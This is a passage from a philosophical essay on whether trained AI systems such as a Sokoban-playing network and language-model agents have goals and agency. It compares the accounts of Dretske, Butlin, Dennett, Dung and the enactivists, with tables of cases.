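| Cheese-maze network | Training, by accident | The cheese clearly, the corner less so | Often | Not tested | Yes, but it sees the maze |
| Simulated fish and fly | A designer's formula; for the fly, also a random draw | Unknown | Not tested | The fish does; not tested in the fly | The frozen fly keeps moving, but so does an untrained one |
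| Language models choosing potions | The model, from a menu | Unknown | Not tested | Gemini did; Claude mostly did not | Only when prompted |
| Language-model agents without a task | The agent, after a prompt to act freely | In its notes | Deleting notes changes skills; nobody edited a goal | Sometimes | Yes, while a program keeps calling the model |
| Language model in a grid world | The prompt | Partly, as a blurred map | Not in one layer; yes in all layers together | Not clearly tested | Only when prompted |

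No case has a clear yes in every column. The strongest evidence that changing an internal goal changes behaviour comes from the Sokoban player and the cheese-maze network, which can pursue very few things. Language-model agents are more versatile. Without a task, they choose projects, stay with them and sometimes find another approach when one fails, but nobody has changed a goal inside one of these agents and seen its behaviour change accordingly.

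The cases also differ in whether anything inside the agent can change its goal, as a lack of salt did in the rats. The Sokoban player has no comparable need and will push boxes towards targets as long as its weights stay the same. An agent built on a language model can write a new goal in its notes, but a new prompt can redirect it just as easily.

Continuing without feedback also means different things for a rat and a neural network. A rat in a box without food keeps pressing the lever by itself, whereas a network computes an action only when a program runs it. In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote that program.

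### The conditioning argument

A critic could accept everything in the table and still deny that any of these systems has a goal. Reinforcement strengthened whatever behaviour had led to reward, or training on text strengthened predictions of what people tend to write next. The resulting weights, together with the current input and any stored activity, determine the next action. On this view, a complete account of the behaviour needs training, weights and inputs but no goals, and attributing a goal to the system only redescribes its conditioning.

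The critic can accept that the interventions succeeded and still describe a plan in the Sokoban network as one more learned link between seeing a board and making a move. The failures also support the critic's view. The CoinRun agent appeared to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved it. GPT-OSS-20B took a detour for a useless key, and Claude built the Game of Life every time it got a clean computer. What these systems encountered in training seems to explain such behaviour better than any goal they had been given.

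The argument's weak step is the inference from "training produced this behaviour" to "goals explain nothing". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that language models only predict words because they were first trained to predict words. This inference ignores later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. It would be the same mistake to treat the Sokoban player's reward as a complete description of what the player does, because the reward does not specify how the network builds its plans or chooses between them.

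A critic might also appeal to the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising some reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among their field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Even if the hypothesis is true, an agent's goal need not be the reward that trained it. For example, the agent that collected keys it could not use was maximising something other than its training reward.

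These replies show that a trained system has an internal organisation worth describing, but not that any part of it should be called a goal.

### Dretske's reply

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave learning the opposite role. In his view, a history of learning is what allows an internal state to explain behaviour by what the state indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions for an output to count as an action:

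1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns to do so partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet while exploring and finds it tasty. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, so pecking in that state keeps getting the bird tasty food, and the link between the state and pecking grows stronger. If the state had occurred with pebbles instead, the link would not have formed. So the bird now pecks partly because of what the state indicates. Dretske was willing to call such a state a belief that red pellets are there.

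A thermostat fails the second and third conditions, because a designer connected its temperature sensor to the heating. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter so much if evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, offers an answer based on control. One of Räz's examples is a program that has to block an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. At first the arrows mean nothing to the program. As rewards change the probabilities that connect arrows to moves, control over the program's responses passes from the designers to the program. If Räz is right, past reinforcement doesn't count against agency, because reinforcement is how a system comes to control its own behaviour.

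However, Dretske's conditions are too broad. Butlin applies them to AlexNet, a network that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity in the network, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda" because it tends to occur when the picture shows a panda. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

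Hull's rat, which presses a lever whenever it hears a tone, would also meet Dretske's conditions. It learned to press when in a certain internal state because that state occurred with the tone, and it may do so without representing food at all. Dretske has a good answer to the claim that internal states explain nothing, but his answer works equally well for habits, so a defence of goals needs something more.

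### Sensitivity to what comes next

Butlin identifies the missing element by comparing supervised learning with reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, which was used to train AlexNet, the system receives the correct answer after each attempt, and its own answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its action helps determine the situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where more reward is available. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and argues that learning of this kind makes a system an agent.

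One common model-free method, Q-learning, shows how this sensitivity arises. After each action, the system adjusts that action's stored value Q in proportion to an error:

error = r + γ × Q(best action in the next situation) − Q(action just taken)

Suppose an agent can press a button for 1 point, which ends the episode, or go through a door for no points. Behind the door, a second button gives 10 points and also ends the episode. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves a value halfway towards its corrected figure. The first time the agent presses the second button, the value of that press rises to 5. The next time it goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of going through the door rises to 2.25. This is more than the first button can ever be worth, and it comes entirely from the points available behind the door.

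The Sokoban player passes this test easily. In the corridor levels, it could put off a push that would have earned an immediate reward but blocked the way.

The bandit network is a harder case. Butlin argues that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because pulling a lever does not change the situation. But Wang and colleagues trained their network over whole episodes, and its pulls affected what it observed afterwards. The network gave up immediate reward to get useful information, which looks like sensitivity to instrumental value, even though its pulls did not change the levers.

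Butlin counts a frozen network as an agent, since its outputs result from the right kind of learning, but not a network that learns by supervised learning to copy another agent's moves. The copy's training contained the right moves but no information about why they were right. Butlin also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This is a serious drawback of making history decisive. If a network trained to copy the Sokoban player developed the same internal plans, every intervention on it would give the same results as on the original, but only the original would be an agent.

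On this account, even a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants can have a goal. Butlin explicitly sets aside the difference between habits and goal-directed behaviour. The account concerns the more basic question of whether the whole system's behaviour can succeed or fail at anything. The critic is right that conditioning produced the behaviour, but conditioning of this kind is one way for a system to acquire a goal.

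### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a stronger claim about systems that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions. Butlin argues that these systems can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons, because they represent what an action would lead to and how valuable that would be, and choose the action on that basis. A purely model-free system does not represent the facts that make its action a good one.

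Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this describes goal-directed control, and that philosophers usually require more for acting for reasons. The brain also calculates outcomes when it adjusts a movement, but the person isn't aware of the calculation and can't reflect on it. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can examine, endorse or revise its reasons, but leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to do so.

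The Sokoban player falls between a stored-value system and a forward searcher. It acts partly on a learned model of what its pushes will do, but it doesn't calculate an expected reward for each complete route. On the less demanding standard, it may act for reasons to a limited extent, though nothing suggests that it can reflect on those reasons.

### Systems that learned from human text

Butlin does not count a language model as an agent if it has learned only to predict text. During such training, the model's guess at one word has no effect on the next passage it receives, so it cannot learn to produce a word for the sake of what follows. When users later have the model generate long texts, each word does become part of the next input, but by then this kind of training is over.

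In the abstract of a later paper, *The agency in language agents* (on PhilPeople), Butlin notes that agents built on such models are not obviously agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. Human writing contains many accounts of people pursuing goals, so a model trained on it may be continuing such an account when it writes "I'll try another route". The model would then resemble the copy of the Sokoban player, because instrumental value explains what the people did but affects the model only through its training data. Among the models that played the potion game, Centaur comes closest to this description, because its developers trained it to predict people's choices in experiments.

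Most current models also undergo reinforcement learning. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, summarises Butlin's verdicts on four kinds of system:

| System | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot without further training | Borderline; it depends on how systematically the model learns from its context |
| Chatbot trained on human ratings | Yes, with reservations, because this training covers single replies and not whole conversations |
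| Simulated characters with memories, reflection and lists of goals | Yes |
| Agent that evaluates its attempts and uses the results in the next one | Yes, clearly |

Models trained by reinforcement on multi-step tasks should have a stronger claim to agency than early chatbots, because each step changes what they observe next. The agents on the simulated island also used their notes to learn from the results of their actions. Claude's repeated failures in the potion game show that a record of past attempts isn't enough if the model doesn't use it.

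As Millière and Buckner report, Butlin thinks that an agent has desires only if it also uses goals in practical reasoning and has acquired an integrated set of them through learning. Most language-model agents don't meet these conditions because designers specify their goals. That reason doesn't apply to agents that aren't given a task, but Nachkov and colleagues' agent repeated an exercise because its notes didn't mention it, so it hardly has an integrated set of goals either.

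Perrier and Bennett (2025) are more sceptical. They argue in *Position* that people wrongly treat language-model agents as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals, and that these agents inherit the unpredictability of their underlying models even when they have external memory. The island experiment offers some evidence on both sides, since one agent kept to a goal through several failures but later settled into a routine.

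### Goals that earn their place by predicting

Dennett's own test for a goal is whether attributing it helps to predict behaviour, and this doesn't depend on a system's history. We can also use the test to check the critic's claim that goals add nothing. If someone blocks the Sokoban player's route, anyone can usefully predict, without knowing its weights, that it will get the box to a target another way. For the CoinRun agent, "it will run to the right" predicts behaviour better than "it will go for the coin", so we shouldn't attribute a coin goal to it.

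Dung adopts this view for a minimal kind of goal-directedness, and holds that the patterns it picks out in behaviour are real, not just an observer's interpretation. On this view, a pocket calculator has no goal of calculating correctly, since it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. A chess program does aim to capture a queen, and a language model trained only on text aims to predict accurately.

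On Dung's account, unlike Dennett's, this is only the lowest level of one of five dimensions of agency. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. The table applies these dimensions to two of the cases.

| Dimension | What it covers | Sokoban player | Language-model agents without a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations; at a higher level, choosing by the value of outcomes | Yes, with some prediction of outcomes | Yes, while their notes preserve the goal |
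| Autonomy | Starting to act without being prompted; at a higher level, learning about the world and forming new goals | Acts throughout the game, but forms no new goals | Need a program to call them, but choose new projects |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | Only inside a game | In OpenLife, on real websites, with some human help |
| Planning | Learning that one step makes a later one possible; at a higher level, planning far ahead | Over dozens of moves | Over many calls, with help from notes |
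| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on reasons | No evidence | Write about their reasons; nobody has shown that this guides them |

Neither system scores higher on every dimension, so the question of which has "more" agency may have no answer. The separate scores are more informative, but they depend on which dimensions are chosen. For example, no dimension measures resistance to being redirected by a change of prompt, although this resistance distinguishes the Sokoban player from agents without a task.

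### The enactive view

Enactivists ask whether success matters to the system itself. Barandiaran and Rama apply this idea to behaviour in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water that deepens it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but many interdependent habits can form an identity that the agent then has to maintain.

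Particular goals connect this overall self-maintenance to particular movements. Barandiaran and Rama's example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but can look for either in several places. If one place fails, the guest tries the next. If they all fail, the guest has to give up this drink and find another way to feel at ease at the party. Behaviour is directed at a goal only if it meets three conditions:

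1. Initiation: the goal has begun to shape the behaviour. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, but bending down for it is directed at the note.
2. Modulation: the agent can correct for small disturbances and change its strategy when something blocks the way.
3. Termination: after succeeding, the agent moves on to something that fits its other goals. After failing, it adjusts its attempt, tries another method or takes up a different goal.

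Termination is the most revealing condition, although a robot that stops when a task is complete may only have reached the end of its instructions. Repeating a failed action is also ambiguous. A person may sensibly knock on a door several times, but a broken washing machine also runs the same programme again, regardless of the result.

The Sokoban player does well on modulation but poorly on termination. When a level becomes unsolvable, it walks in circles until time runs out, because it has nothing else to pursue. Claude seems to behave like the washing machine when it retries failed recipes in the potion game. The best match is the island agent that added cubes when its rock proved too low. Other agents on the island also moved from one activity to another without being told to.

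None of these systems meets the demand for self-maintenance. A frozen network's weights do not change with use, so it has no habits that grow stronger with repetition. OpenLife's agents come closer, because they rewrite the files that guide their later behaviour, but people paid for them and repaired their failures. *Transforming Agency* (2024), an enactive study of language models, also concludes that they are not autonomous agents.

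Self-maintenance is harder to test than the three behavioural conditions of initiation, modulation and termination. Barandiaran and Rama allow that a migrating bird can still be heading for a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, so a goal need not help the animal survive. It only has to belong to the organisation that the animal maintains, but almost any lasting pursuit could meet that requirement. Researchers can study the behavioural conditions in machines without settling what counts as self-maintenance, and it would be useful to know which machines meet them.

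### Disagreements about facts and about the word

The next table shows which systems would count as agents on four of these accounts. Some entries apply an account to a system its author did not discuss.

| System | Dretske | Butlin | Dennett | Barandiaran and Rama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Rat pressing from habit | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rat is an agent, but the press may be blind repetition |
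| Sokoban player | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network trained only to copy the Sokoban player's moves | Yes | No | Yes | No |

No experiment on the finished network could settle the disagreement in the last row. Everyone can agree on how the copy behaves, how it learned and what its units do, and still disagree on whether it is an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) uses another standard, defining agency as the ability to model what would result from different actions. The Sokoban player might have this ability, but a rat's habitual press would not be evidence that the rat has it.

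The choice of definition still has practical consequences. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that people rely on machines but trust agents, and may give agents responsibilities they would not give to a machine. They recommend keeping fail-safes on systems that only resemble agents. But an agent can be untrustworthy too, so before removing a fail-safe, people should know how the system will behave when its circumstances change.

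This debate tends to obscure several questions of fact. Would GPT-5 look for another recipe if the one it kept repeating stopped working? Would editing the goal in o3's notes on ant colonies have changed its project? Has a given language model learned to work out means to an end, or does it imitate people who do? *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems that store and stabilise information about them. The results could change the entries in the table of cases, whichever definition of agency one prefers.

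### What "precursor" could mean

People sometimes call minimal autonomy a precursor of fuller autonomy. They may mean that it develops into fuller autonomy, that it is one part of fuller autonomy, or that the two differ only in degree.

Some evidence suggests that agency can develop within a single system. Butlin holds that a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of its behaviour, and the Sokoban player's plans formed gradually during training. But more training does not always bring more autonomy. Rats' lever pressing usually starts out goal-directed and can become habitual with practice. In Ingel and colleagues' grid, measured autonomy fell as the agent learned to follow the food. Reinforcement learning on specific tasks also made Qwen3-4B explore less.

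The evidence suggests that agency involves separate capacities rather than different amounts of a single one. The Sokoban player plans dozens of moves ahead but cannot take up a new goal. A bacterium, which Dung credits with goals, starts its own movements and keeps itself alive without any evident planning. If planning and self-maintenance can occur separately, improving one will not necessarily produce the other.

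van Lier and Muñoz-Gil separate two kinds of autonomy that are easy to confuse. A self-driven system can keep going without human feedback, like a robotic laboratory that designs its next experiment from the results of the last one. An authentic system's behaviour also depends on what that particular individual has experienced and learned. By this standard, a single-celled organism is not authentic, because its response to light depends on its species and not on its own past. They judge that language models are not yet agents, but that combining models with memory and tools might produce one.

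Researchers could already test for this distinction by giving identical copies of a model different experiences, removing any instructions about what to pursue, and seeing whether the copies later choose different goals for reasons traceable to those experiences. The existing evidence is mixed. Claude's repeated choice of the Game of Life looks more like the response of a species. The island agent's return to the rock depended on a note about an earlier failure, but this shows an influence on one project, not a lasting change in what the agent cares about.

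The most defensible claim is that strategy switching and persistence are parts of fuller autonomy. An agent that formed its own goals would seldom achieve them if it could not change a failing method or act without constant reward. Minimal autonomy is therefore useful for fuller autonomy, and perhaps necessary, but that is no reason to expect a system with minimal autonomy to develop the fuller kind.
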